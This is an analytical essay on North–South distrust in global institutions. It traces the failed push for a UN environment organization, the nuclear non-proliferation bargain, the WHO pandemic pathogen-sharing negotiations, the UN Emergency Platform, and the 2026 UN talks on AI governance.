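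Brazil gave delegations a new text on 16 June and three days to agree on it. To save time, it asked them to define a "red line" strictly, as wording their governments could not accept. Something a government wanted to add did not count, however strongly it felt.

This rule helped Brazil finish on time, but it put supporters of a UNEO at a disadvantage because they wanted to add an organization that the United States opposed. Brazil itself had preferred an umbrella organization for sustainable development. It might have produced the same text under other rules, because consensus favours the side that wants less.

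Shortly after two in the morning on 19 June, Brazil's foreign minister told the delegates that a final text would be ready by seven. When the delegates accepted it around midday, the African governments gave up their demand. They had gained universal membership and a promise to concentrate UNEP's headquarters work in Nairobi. When the conference closed three days later, Kenya welcomed the outcome as balanced.

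Some African leaders had not given up, and on 22 June President Macky Sall of Senegal told the conference that Africa expected a decision to turn UNEP into a specialized agency. Rumours circulated all day that one or two delegations would try to put the UNEO back into the text. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the United States had warned it would reopen some of the other most difficult passages if they did. No delegation took the risk, and the Republic of Congo said only that it hoped the discussion would continue.

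The American threat worked because other governments had a lot to lose. The G77 had secured a reference to common but differentiated responsibilities and safeguards against green conditions and trade barriers. The EU had little money to offer in return for support because the eurozone was in a debt crisis.

Countries that opposed a UNEO could still support UNEP. Brazil pledged $6 million to a UNEP fund for developing countries, and China's premier, Wen Jiabao, offered a similar amount.

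### Vijge's three explanations

The Dutch researcher Marjanneke Vijge tried to explain why decades of discussion had changed so little. Vijge studied official documents, interviewed 22 scholars and practitioners, and applied three theories of how institutions develop.

The first theory emphasizes history and power. Governments had responded to each complaint about poor coordination by adding another coordinating body, which made the system more complicated and harder to reorganize completely. This is path dependence, in which earlier decisions make some later ones easier and others harder. Unequal power reinforced the pattern, because the United States and China were doubtful about major reform and developing countries feared that the North would control a new organization.

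The second theory is about habits of debate. Governments and experts had produced about 40 proposals or calls for an environment organization, and new working groups kept returning to the same ideas. Officials felt they had to do something about the environment, and setting up a committee was easy. Many of the discussions were also among environment ministers, who had no authority over trade or finance.

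The third explanation is that governments calculated their own interests. Many preferred a weak UNEP because it could not restrict them. Reform was expensive and its results were uncertain, and most governments cared more about security or the economy. One of Vijge's interviewees suspected that France had campaigned for a UNEO because this was a free way to look good on the environment.

Vijge concluded that the three explanations complement each other, which is reasonable but leaves open which mattered most. Path dependence is the least satisfying on its own, because governments sometimes make large changes, as when they replaced the GATT with the WTO after nearly 50 years. Habit may explain why officials kept holding meetings, but not why the United States threatened to reopen a finished agreement. Calculated interest explains that threat much better, as well as France's failure to offer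 money.

The interviews are also weaker evidence about the South than about the UN and Europe. Vijge's account of Southern fears relies partly on a Dutch foreign ministry official. The governments' own statements from 2007 and the G77's wording from 2012 are better evidence, and they confirm that the fears were real.

### Whose opposition mattered most?

The United States did more than any other government to keep a UNEO out of the Rio+20 document. It opposed the idea in every round and made the threat that ended the last attempt. Canada, Japan and Russia also opposed it, so a UNEO would have faced substantial opposition even if every developing country had supported it.

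But governments have created other institutions over American objections. They adopted the treaty for the International Criminal Court in 1998 by 120 votes to seven, with the United States and China opposed. In January 2009, 75 states signed the treaty for the International Renewable Energy Agency after Germany, Denmark and Spain decided not to wait for agreement in the UN. The United States signed it five months later.

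The EU and the African Group together had about 80 members in 2012, enough to start an environment agency in the same way. The agency could have managed without American contributions at first. Simon reports that Europe provided four-fifths of the $89.4 million that UNEP's Environment Fund received in 2008.

An agency without the United States, China, India and Brazil would have had serious problems, though. The General Assembly would have had to agree to hand over UNEP's staff and property. If it refused, there would have been two environmental bodies in Nairobi, and Europe would probably have paid for most of both. The energy agency didn't have this problem because it didn't replace an existing body. European governments may have been sensible not to go ahead, but their decision suggests that a UNEO was not very important to them.

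Southern distrust mattered most because it divided the G77. The group took no position, so Washington could present a UNEO as a European project. If the G77 had backed its African members, the United States would have had to resist a large majority in public, as it did at the 1992 Earth Summit when it refused to sign the biodiversity treaty. Brazil, China and India therefore contributed to the result, even though the draft does not list them among the governments that wanted to delete the agency.

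Other organizations made reform harder too. By 2010, 44 UN institutions had some responsibility for the environment, and many did not want UNEP to coordinate them. The Mexican and Swiss ambassadors said the more powerful treaty secretariats had an attitude of "What is mine is mine and as to yours, we can negotiate". During the Rio+20 talks on UNEP, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted "a flurry of faxes and memos" from parts of the UN with something to lose.

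These organizations could lobby governments but not overrule them. Governments can merge UN bodies when money is short. Inter Press Service's *Nature and the Environment* (2026), an opinion article, notes that the UN is trying to cut spending by about 20 percent and that the General Assembly has agreed to combine two training institutes. But those institutes are small, and the Assembly has control over them that it lacks over the environmental treaties.

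Governments also disagreed about what was wrong. Simon thought in 2011 that they had reached a consensus that the system needed reform and on the main tasks it should perform. Vijge found that they still had no clear account of the problem. Both were right up to a point, because governments agreed on a list of tasks but not on why UNEP was failing to perform them:

- The EU blamed UNEP's low status, so it wanted a specialized agency.
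- The United States blamed duplication and waste, so it wanted savings.
- The G77 blamed a lack of money and technology, so it wanted more of both.

The United States and the G77 failed to agree on a diagnosis partly because their interests conflicted. Each side's explanation suited its own interests, since the American one required no new spending and the G77's required no outside scrutiny of its members. Better analysis might have narrowed these differences a little.

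### What universal membership changed

The General Assembly carried out the Rio+20 decision in December 2012, and three months later it renamed the Governing Council the UN Environment Assembly (UNEA). Mexico had suggested a similar name in the June draft. The renaming gives some idea of how much difference a grander institution without new powers would have made.

Giving every country a seat increased UNEP's funding from the UN's regular budget, from about $14 million for 2012 and 2013 together to about $35 million for the following two years. But this was a small part of UNEP's income, and the change did not persuade donors to give more voluntarily. The Environment Fund received around $70 million a year in the late 2010s, less than in 2008 even before adjusting for inflation.

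UNEA's most important decision came in March 2022, when it agreed to start negotiations on a treaty to end plastic pollution. Rwanda and Peru wrote the leading draft. Under the old rules, either country might have had no vote, because only 58 states held seats at a time. However, the old Governing Council had also started treaty negotiations, on mercury, in 2009, soon after the United States dropped its objections, and governments adopted that treaty four years later. The plastics negotiators failed to agree on a text in Busan in 2024 and again in Geneva in 2025. Oil-producing states opposed limits on production, and expanding UNEP's governing body from 58 members to 193 did not change their position.

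UNEA has also failed to agree on divisive subjects such as geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to reduce warming. In 2019 Switzerland and several other countries, including some in Africa, proposed a study of it. Switzerland withdrew the draft after the United States and Saudi Arabia objected. It withdrew another in 2024, when many African governments wanted a commitment not to use sunlight-reflecting technology at all. UNEA's rules allow decisions by majority vote, but members nearly always seek consensus.

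Universal membership has not led to the inspections or conditions on aid that the G77 feared in 2012. It gave small states a permanent vote in UNEA, but UNEA still can't require anyone to act, and it meets only every two years, whereas the old Council met every year alongside the ministers' forum.

### The Global Pact for the Environment

France tried a different approach in 2017, when President Emmanuel Macron brought the UN the Global Pact for the Environment, a proposed treaty that would not create a new organization. A group of lawyers led by Laurent Fabius, a former French prime minister, had written a 26-article draft meant to make general principles binding, such as the duty to take precautions and the rule that polluters should pay. The draft also included a right to a healthy environment and common but differentiated responsibilities.

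The pact avoided several of the South's old objections. It did not threaten UNEP's headquarters in Nairobi, and it provided for no loans or trade penalties. A committee of experts would have reviewed how countries carried it out, without punishing them. In May 2018 the General Assembly voted 143 to five, with seven abstentions, to study whether such a treaty was needed. The United States, Russia, Turkey, Syria and the Philippines voted against. Most G77 members voted in favour, though supporting a study committed them to little.

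A working group then met three times in Nairobi in 2019, with Lebanon and Portugal as co-chairs. The UN Secretary-General had reported that international environmental law had gaps and lacked general principles that applied to every subject. The United States, Russia and some other governments disputed that this was a problem or that a new treaty would solve it. Others worried that general principles would interfere with bargains they had made in particular treaties. Since the group worked by consensus, the large majority in the General Assembly did not help the pact's supporters. They settled for a recommendation that governments adopt a non-binding political declaration.

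The case supports the view that Southern distrust was not the main obstacle to every reform. Governments abandoned the treaty even though it would have created no new organization and most developing countries had agreed to consider it. The United States was again opposed, the dispute over what was wrong recurred, and the supporters were again weak. They could have negotiated a treaty among themselves but did not.

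Governments adopted the declaration in Nairobi in March 2022. In July the General Assembly recognized a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment by 161 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The United States voted for that resolution, which, like the declaration, was not binding.

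## How did the same disputes shape nuclear, pandemic and emergency bodies?

Distributional suspicion is the expectation that a new institution will burden one's own group while others get the benefits and the control. It has also affected institutions for catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war or an extreme pandemic, which could kill or gravely harm a large share of humanity. Governments have tried to overcome this suspicion by offering poorer countries something specific for joining, or by appealing to a shared danger. Specific offers seem to have worked better, but there are few cases to judge by.

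### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons. These are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons.

The countries without nuclear weapons received two promises in return, neither with a deadline. Article IV gives members an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and says those with the technology should help others to develop it, with particular attention to poorer regions. Article VI requires every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

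The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments created in Vienna in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to build them. Under these checks, known as safeguards, a government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors count, seal and film it so that nobody can secretly divert uranium from a power station to a bomb.

The IAEA also helps countries use nuclear technology for medicine, farming and energy, which it calls technical cooperation. It has supported cancer treatment in many poor countries, and in the 1990s it helped rid Zanzibar's main island of the tsetse fly by releasing sterilized males. G77's *IAEA matters* quotes the agency's founding purpose, to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity. The G77 therefore sees this help as central to the agency's work.

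### How the IAEA pays for each side of the bargain

The IAEA pays for safeguards mainly from its regular budget, which comes from members' compulsory dues. The regular budget also covers the staff who manage technical cooperation projects, but technical cooperation depends mostly on a separate fund. Members agree on a target for this fund, but payments are voluntary, so a government can give less than its share without breaking any rule.

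In November 2025 an IAEA committee was considering up to €100.7 million for the fund. The G77 (2025) complained at the time that members had paid a lower share of that year's target than in previous years. The agency also approves some projects before it has money for them. In an earlier statement, the G77 (2025) put the cost of these unfunded projects at about €59 million in 2025, or nearly 60 percent of the fund's budget.

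Voluntary payments of all kinds provided 34.7 percent of the IAEA's revenue in 2025 and fell 5.1 percent from the year before, according to the G77 (2026). In budget talks in February 2026, the group said it wants the fund's targets to keep pace with the regular budget and to reflect the growing number of countries that draw on the fund (G77, 2026).

The EU expects safeguards to need more money too, because the amount of material under inspection keeps growing and the IAEA is legally obliged to check it. The agency has no such obligation to equip cancer clinics. Compulsory dues are not fully reliable either. The EU reported that members still owed the regular budget €124.2 million, nearly a third of the dues for 2025.

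Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) went further than the G77, complaining of a "hyperfocus on safeguards" that took up most of the regular budget. This is an exaggeration, since safeguards are the largest programme but take about two-fifths of that budget. Iran also has an obvious interest in the matter, because inspectors have questioned its nuclear work for more than 20 years. The G77's complaint is more modest and better supported. Members share the expense of inspections through the regular budget but leave much of the promised help to voluntary contributions, as they did with UNEP's work.

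From 1971, the IAEA charged poorer members less than their full share of the cost of safeguards, including inspections. In 2003, governments agreed to phase out the discount slowly.

### Haves and have-nots

India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the treaty's division of countries into nuclear and non-nuclear states discriminatory. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". Pakistan and Israel also stayed out of the treaty and built weapons. The five recognized nuclear powers let inspectors into only the civilian sites they choose to offer.

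The nuclear powers have dismantled most of the warheads they had in the 1980s, but none of the five has given up its weapons. In 2017, 122 states, most of them developing countries, voted for a treaty to ban nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

Limits on access to technology have also caused resentment. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricting what they would sell. Many developing countries thought this took back part of what Article IV had promised them. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction, although India had never signed the treaty. The exemption gave India much of the trade that members had given up weapons to obtain.

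About 190 states have nevertheless joined. It's hard to tell how much the offer of technology contributed, because they had other reasons to join. Many had no realistic prospect of building a bomb and wanted assurance that their neighbours would not build one. Others relied on American or Soviet protection, and both powers pressed them to sign. Argentina and Brazil joined only in the 1990s, after they had mastered much of the technology and ended their nuclear rivalry.

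The negotiations are better evidence that the offer mattered. Mexico and other countries without nuclear weapons insisted on stronger wording about disarmament and technology sharing, and they got some of it. They would hardly have used their bargaining power to strengthen promises they considered worthless.

A later change partly tests whether countries accept inspections without getting anything new in return. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. More than 140 states now apply it, although it brings them no extra technology. It adds little burden for most of them because they have hardly any nuclear material to inspect. Brazil and Egypt, which would be affected more, have refused. Brazil says the nuclear powers should disarm first, and Egypt objects that Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation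 Treaty.

The technology can also increase the danger that the inspections are meant to reduce. The political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in 2014 that countries receiving IAEA help related to nuclear fuel were more likely to pursue weapons. Helping a country treat cancer carries much less risk, so the choice of benefit matters to anyone who wants to copy this bargain, including those who have proposed a similar agency for AI.

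### Vaccines in return for pathogens

Developing countries have more direct bargaining power in negotiations over pandemics, because new diseases often appear on their territory and scientists elsewhere need the samples. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu viruses to WHO laboratories after an Australian company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia feared it could not afford.

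Governments responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. A vaccine maker that receives flu samples through the WHO's network must sign a contract, in which it usually promises the WHO part of its production in a pandemic. Companies that use the network also help pay for it. But the framework covers only influenza, so it did not apply to COVID-19.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. When scientists in southern Africa quickly reported the omicron variant in November 2021, many governments banned flights from the region. By then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a vaccine dose. African governments could reasonably conclude that sharing information openly had harmed them and brought little in return.

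The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. In committee the day before, 124 countries had voted in favour, none had voted against and 11 had abstained. The United States took no part because it was leaving the WHO.

Article 12 of the agreement sets up the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. According to the text in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), the exchange should work as follows in a pandemic emergency:

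1. Countries rapidly share samples of the pathogen and its genetic sequence.
2. Laboratories and companies use them to develop vaccines, treatments and tests.
3. Each participating manufacturer gives the WHO rapid access to a share of what it makes, with a target of 20 percent. At least 10 percent of production must be a donation, and the WHO can buy the rest of the share at affordable prices.
4. The WHO distributes these products according to risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

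A company making 50 million doses a month would therefore aim to set aside 10 million for the WHO. At least 5 million would be free. The other 40 million would still go to whoever had ordered them.

The Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) described a fixed share of production as one of the developing countries' key requests. The agreement only partly met this request. The 20 percent share is a target, with "flexibility" above the 10 percent donation, and only "participating" manufacturers have to contribute. If large companies stay out, 20 percent of the other manufacturers' production might be a small amount.

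In 2025, negotiators settled the dispute over technology last, after working for more than 24 hours on the final day. Some countries wanted stronger obligations to share it, while others insisted that sharing remain voluntary. The final text refers to transfer "as mutually agreed", wording that developing countries had already resisted in environmental talks.

The South won one useful protection, a requirement that all parts of the PABS system start at the same time. Companies therefore can't use the system to get pathogens for years while governments are still discussing how to share vaccines.

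### The unfinished annex

Governments left most of the details of the exchange to an annex. The agreement can't open for signature until they adopt the annex, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026). It then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, as CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* explains. No country or company has to share anything under the agreement yet.

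Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and the Assembly gave them up to another year. In July they began discussing a "federated" model from the Africa Group and a "hybrid" model from the EU. Buder (2026) compared the two in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*.

| Question | Africa Group's federated model | EU's hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls samples and raw data? | The countries that provide them, through national and regional centres | Existing laboratories and databases, under common rules |
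| How do users get access? | They accept legal obligations early, before they receive the data | They choose between several routes with different conditions |
| What is the main advantage? | Countries know who is using their data and what those users owe | More scientists and companies are likely to take part |
| What is the main risk? | Research slows down, or users look for pathogens elsewhere | Companies use the easier routes and owe little or nothing |

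The hardest question is when a contract should start to bind a user. In December 2025, more than 80 countries, mostly from the Africa Group or the Group for Equity, proposed standard contracts that would link access to benefits from the start. The EU and other industrialized countries warned that applying every obligation from the earliest stage of research would burden small companies and encourage people to avoid the system.

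In *Developing Countries Unite Over Need for Binding Contracts With Pharma*, Cullinan (2026) reports that the EU opposed such contracts and that its chief negotiator criticized a "transactional approach". Indonesia replied that there was "nothing unusual" about wanting to know what each side had promised. Buder describes a narrower disagreement, in which both models include some kind of binding contract.

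The statements at the May 2026 Assembly were blunter. Namibia warned against using "shall" for the duties to share pathogens while leaving benefits as "options". Pakistan said a hybrid system would protect the commercial privileges of a few manufacturers. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) collected these statements for the Third World Network in *PABS negotiations extended; legal certainty stressed by developing countries*, along with the EU's reply that it had worked hard to find possible compromises and had hoped to finish that month.

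Developing countries broadly agree on contracts but disagree on some other issues. Brazil and Botswana wanted to finish in 2026, while many others warned against rushing. Paraguay worried that the system would create extra work for countries with few experts. The Group for Equity includes China and India, which have large vaccine industries. Their companies might owe doses under the system, while many African countries would mainly receive them.

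### How much is a pathogen worth?

Some supporters of fairer access doubt that pathogens give poor countries much bargaining power. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, pointed out that a company can often get a virus or its sequence from another source. It would then be hard to prove which sample led to a vaccine. He recommended enforcing the duty to share when governments approve a product for sale, because a company can't avoid that step.

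COVID-19 supports the first part of his argument. Once a virus's genetic sequence is public, the country of origin has little left to withhold. Scientists in China published the COVID-19 virus's sequence in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days, without a physical sample.

Pakistan answered a similar argument in November 2026, saying that "availability somewhere" was not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). A company might pay for speed and legal certainty, which gives developing countries some bargaining power, though less than sole control of a virus would.

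The markets that matter most to large vaccine makers are in rich countries, so Love's alternative would require Northern governments to impose the duty on companies that supply their own voters. They could do this more effectively than Malawi could, but Malawi would again depend on their goodwill.

The United States has meanwhile made its own agreements, including with Nigeria and Zambia. Patnaik (2026), in *A Closer Look*, introduced a collection of the terms in those two agreements on sharing specimens and biological data. Such deals could weaken the Africa Group's position, since a government that obtains samples from individual countries has less need of a common system. South Centre's *Intergovernmental Working Group on the WHO Pandemic Agreement (IGWG)* (2026), a statement by a research body for developing countries, recommended that governments share pathogens mainly through the PABS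 system. A ministry that needs health funding this year may still prefer an American offer to doses in a future pandemic.

Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. The November round also ended without an annex. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Informal talks continued in Geneva in the first week of December.

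World leaders and WHO officials have made many general appeals for an agreement. In June 2026, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) urged governments to finish what the world had started. The UN General Assembly called for a conclusion that autumn, and WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, reminded negotiators in November that a pathogen anywhere could threaten everyone. Negotiators are still arguing about who signs a contract and when, though hardly any of them dispute the shared threat.

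### An Emergency Platform without an exchange

In March 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform for "complex global shocks", meaning crises that badly affect much of the world and spread from one part of life to another. These might include a pandemic, a vast cyberattack, a breakdown in food trade or an unforeseen danger. The platform was a plan for quickly bringing together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and others when a shock occurred, rather than a new organization with its own building and staff.

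Guterres wanted the General Assembly to give him "standing authority" to start the platform. He would have consulted governments and the heads of the main UN bodies first, but would not have needed a new vote each time. The platform would have run for a limited period, and participants would have had to promise help and be accountable for delivering it.

Many G77 members feared that the Secretary-General could declare a global emergency and bring in outside governments or companies to deal with events inside a country that had not asked for their help. Guterres said the platform would respect sovereignty, but the definition of a shock was broad and left much to his judgement.

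They also objected to the mandate. The UN Charter already gives emergency roles to the General Assembly, the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council, and the WHO leads on health. Developing countries have a large majority in the Assembly, so they had reason to prefer that it make the decision, rather than an official who depends on the support of the major powers.

In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, world leaders upheld the Secretary-General's existing role in calling governments together and asked him to "consider approaches" to a stronger UN response "within existing authorities" and in consultation with member states. They gave him no standing authority and dropped the name Emergency Platform.

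The South did not unite behind every sovereignty objection to the pact. On the day of its adoption, Russia tried to add a paragraph against UN intervention in countries' domestic affairs. The Republic of Congo, speaking for African states, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to seven, with 15 abstentions.

The platform offered poorer countries faster coordination but no agreed amount of money, food or medicine. Any help would have depended on what others promised after the shock began. An appeal to shared danger seems to have failed here, but the evidence is weak because governments never voted on the platform itself, and some might have opposed the new authority even with a large emergency fund attached. They also may not have thought they needed it, since Guterres had set up a crisis group on food, energy and finance in 2022 without any new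 powers.

### The proposed Global Environment Agency

In 2021, Dahl and Sylvia Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen, a governance researcher in the Netherlands, proposed a Global Environment Agency more ambitious than the UNEO that France and the EU wanted. It could grow out of UNEP and would gradually acquire "binding, supranational authority in certain essential areas", so it could overrule national governments there. Its work would include collecting scientific knowledge, making rules, helping countries carry them out, settling disputes and learning from its own mistakes.

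Dahl and Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen take distrust between North and South seriously. They want the agency to build trust and justice by holding states to account and helping to settle their disputes. They also want it to have enough money to help countries apply environmental law.

The agency could give small countries powers and protections they lack now. An island state might be able to bring a complaint against a large polluter, and majority voting would stop a single government from blocking rules the island needs to survive. If every country had one vote, developing countries would also have a majority.

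But the same powers would alarm other members of the G77. The agency would take over tasks that national governments were "not able or willing to perform". A government unable to protect a forest might welcome help, but the agency could also overrule a government that was unwilling to protect one. China, which had refused even monitoring, would be very unlikely to accept such an agency. Northern governments would also hesitate to let a majority of poorer countries make rules for them.

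Dahl and Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen suggest starting with climate change. One of their first steps would be to allow majority decisions in the UN climate talks. Mexico and Papua New Guinea proposed something similar in 2011, but governments never agreed to it. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters have resisted voting in those talks since the 1990s, so countries in the South also disagree with each other on this issue.

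Governments have never negotiated over a Global Environment Agency, so nobody knows whether its benefits would persuade developing countries to join. After their experience with Agenda 21, those countries would probably want donors to name a sum in advance.

### Did specific offers win more participation?

The nuclear treaty is the only one of the four that now binds nearly every country. Its exchange probably helped, but so did security concerns and pressure from the superpowers. The pandemic exchange won 124 votes in committee, but voting for a text commits a government to much less than ratifying it. The Emergency Platform had no comparable offer and lost its main feature. This pattern suggests that specific offers help, but three cases that differ in so many other ways can't prove that the offers caused the outcomes.

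Broad agreement about a danger can be enough to get most states to join a treaty when membership demands little. Nearly 190 states belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. It bans biological weapons and promises cooperation in peaceful biology, but it has no inspectors and no large fund. Governments have spent decades discussing how to strengthen it without agreeing on a system of inspections.

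The most convincing cases are narrower agreements in which both sides knew roughly what they would receive and when. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol soon after governments created its Multilateral Fund, and the 2011 flu framework addressed Indonesia's complaint through contracts that companies signed. The nuclear treaty's promises of technology and disarmament were much vaguer, and members still argue about whether anyone has kept them.

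Specific terms also give governments more to argue about. The pandemic negotiators could have finished sooner by promising fair access in general language, but developing countries had seen during COVID-19 that such a promise might achieve little. Companies may avoid the system if the contracts are too strict, but contracts that are too loose may make the countries where the next outbreak starts slower to share what they find.

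## How would these suspicions shape a global body for AI risks?

In 2026 developing countries asked for much the same things in UN meetings on artificial intelligence (AI) as they had in environmental talks: money, technology, a say in the rules and room for policies of their own. They have less to bargain with on AI, because many of them own forests and species that other countries want to protect, but very few make frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at any given time. China does, so AI also divides the South in a new way.

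### From Geneva to Bridgetown

In 2025 the General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts to inform it. Neither can make rules. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Secretary-General Guterres later said that 111 of those countries had never taken part in a discussion of AI before.

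Earlier AI agreements had included few countries. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven rich countries of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while a hundred states had joined none.

Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China in Geneva, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The group wanted finance, technology transfer and long-term help for universities and regulators, with full respect for national sovereignty and "policy space". It accepted that AI should be safe and under human oversight, but said countries would need concrete support to put these principles into practice. It asked only for "voluntary" financing, which is surprising after its experience with UNEP and the IAEA.

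In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre went further, calling on governments to make technology transfer mandatory and to treat AI training data as a sovereign resource. It also called for "interoperability, not uniformity", meaning national rules that work together without being the same.

The organizers had spent six months gathering views beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank training and other capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Governments may still worry about safety, since a ministry without engineers cannot test a model and needs training before it can do much about the risks. But the ranking suggests that they would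 want a universal body to spend its money on capacity-building first.

Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations had raised AI at the General Assembly in September, compared with five four years earlier. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) puts the count at 135 leaders. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She also objected to their having to accept standards they had little part in writing, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

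On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include common ways of testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply the rules. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

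Participants in Bridgetown also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Pooling would give countries access to more chips than each could buy alone. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI with a target of $3 billion, UN Geneva (2026) reports. If the G77's 134 members divided that equally, each would get about $22 million. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, this would buy fewer than 750 chips, with nothing left for a building, electricity or engineers. Fifteen countries that pooled their shares could buy about 11,000, but they would have to agree on which country hosts the chips and who may use them.

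The main opposition came from the United States. It was the only country to push back when the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP, *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The US government still sent an adviser to Geneva, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

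### Smaller groups in Shanghai and Paris

China has meanwhile founded its own organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. China and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua, China's official news agency, lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the other signatories in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) also reports 29 signatories.

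Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as China's answer to the call of the Global South. But most of the South has not joined. Tanner and colleagues summarize a meeting where speakers noted that few African countries and no Western ones had signed, and thought WAICO offered few clear commitments. Schoemaker's *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (2026) points out that WAICO is a body for cooperation, not for making rules. Developing countries therefore have little to fear from it, but it would do little to limit dangerous AI.

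France organized a smaller group around safety. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Anadolu's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). Two weeks later President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government. Bahrain was the only G77 member among the first six countries, which did not include the United States or China.

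Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) says that AI should be "widely available to all", but its signatories' first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The companies also promised ways to shut their systems down, though the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). OpenAI and Anthropic signed, so the Paris Call includes some of the most important developers without their government. It still gives most developing countries no part in writing the framework and no particular reason to join.

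Many developing countries will join a small group that offers something useful. The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership on the supply of chips and minerals. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama, all G77 members, joined it in June 2026. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, which looks like a sensible way to avoid depending on either the United States or China.

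### Do the environmental objections fit AI?

| Environmental objection | Counterpart in AI | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on aid and loans | Licences for chips and limits on access to models | Close, and harder to escape |
| Green trade barriers | Safety rules for entering a market | Partial, because most developing countries buy AI and sell little |
| Technology transfer | Computing power and models | Close, but sharing the technology can itself be dangerous |
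| Development as the frame | AI for development | Close in wording, weaker in logic |
| Common but differentiated responsibilities | Heavier duties for frontier developers | Good for the United States, awkward for China |
| UNEP's seat in Nairobi | The seat of an AI body | Weak so far |

Export licences resemble loan conditions because the supplier decides who gets something valuable and on what terms. Since 2022 the United States has required licences for sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales to most of the world, including India, Brazil and every African country, while exempting 18 close partners. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before most of it took effect.

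Conditions on a chip licence can be harder to refuse than conditions on a loan. India could finish the Narmada dam without the World Bank, but it could not build a leading data centre alone. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly to American designs. Access to models is also uncertain. In mid-2026 the US government put the release of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, on hold. Anthropic has since released a newer version, but Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

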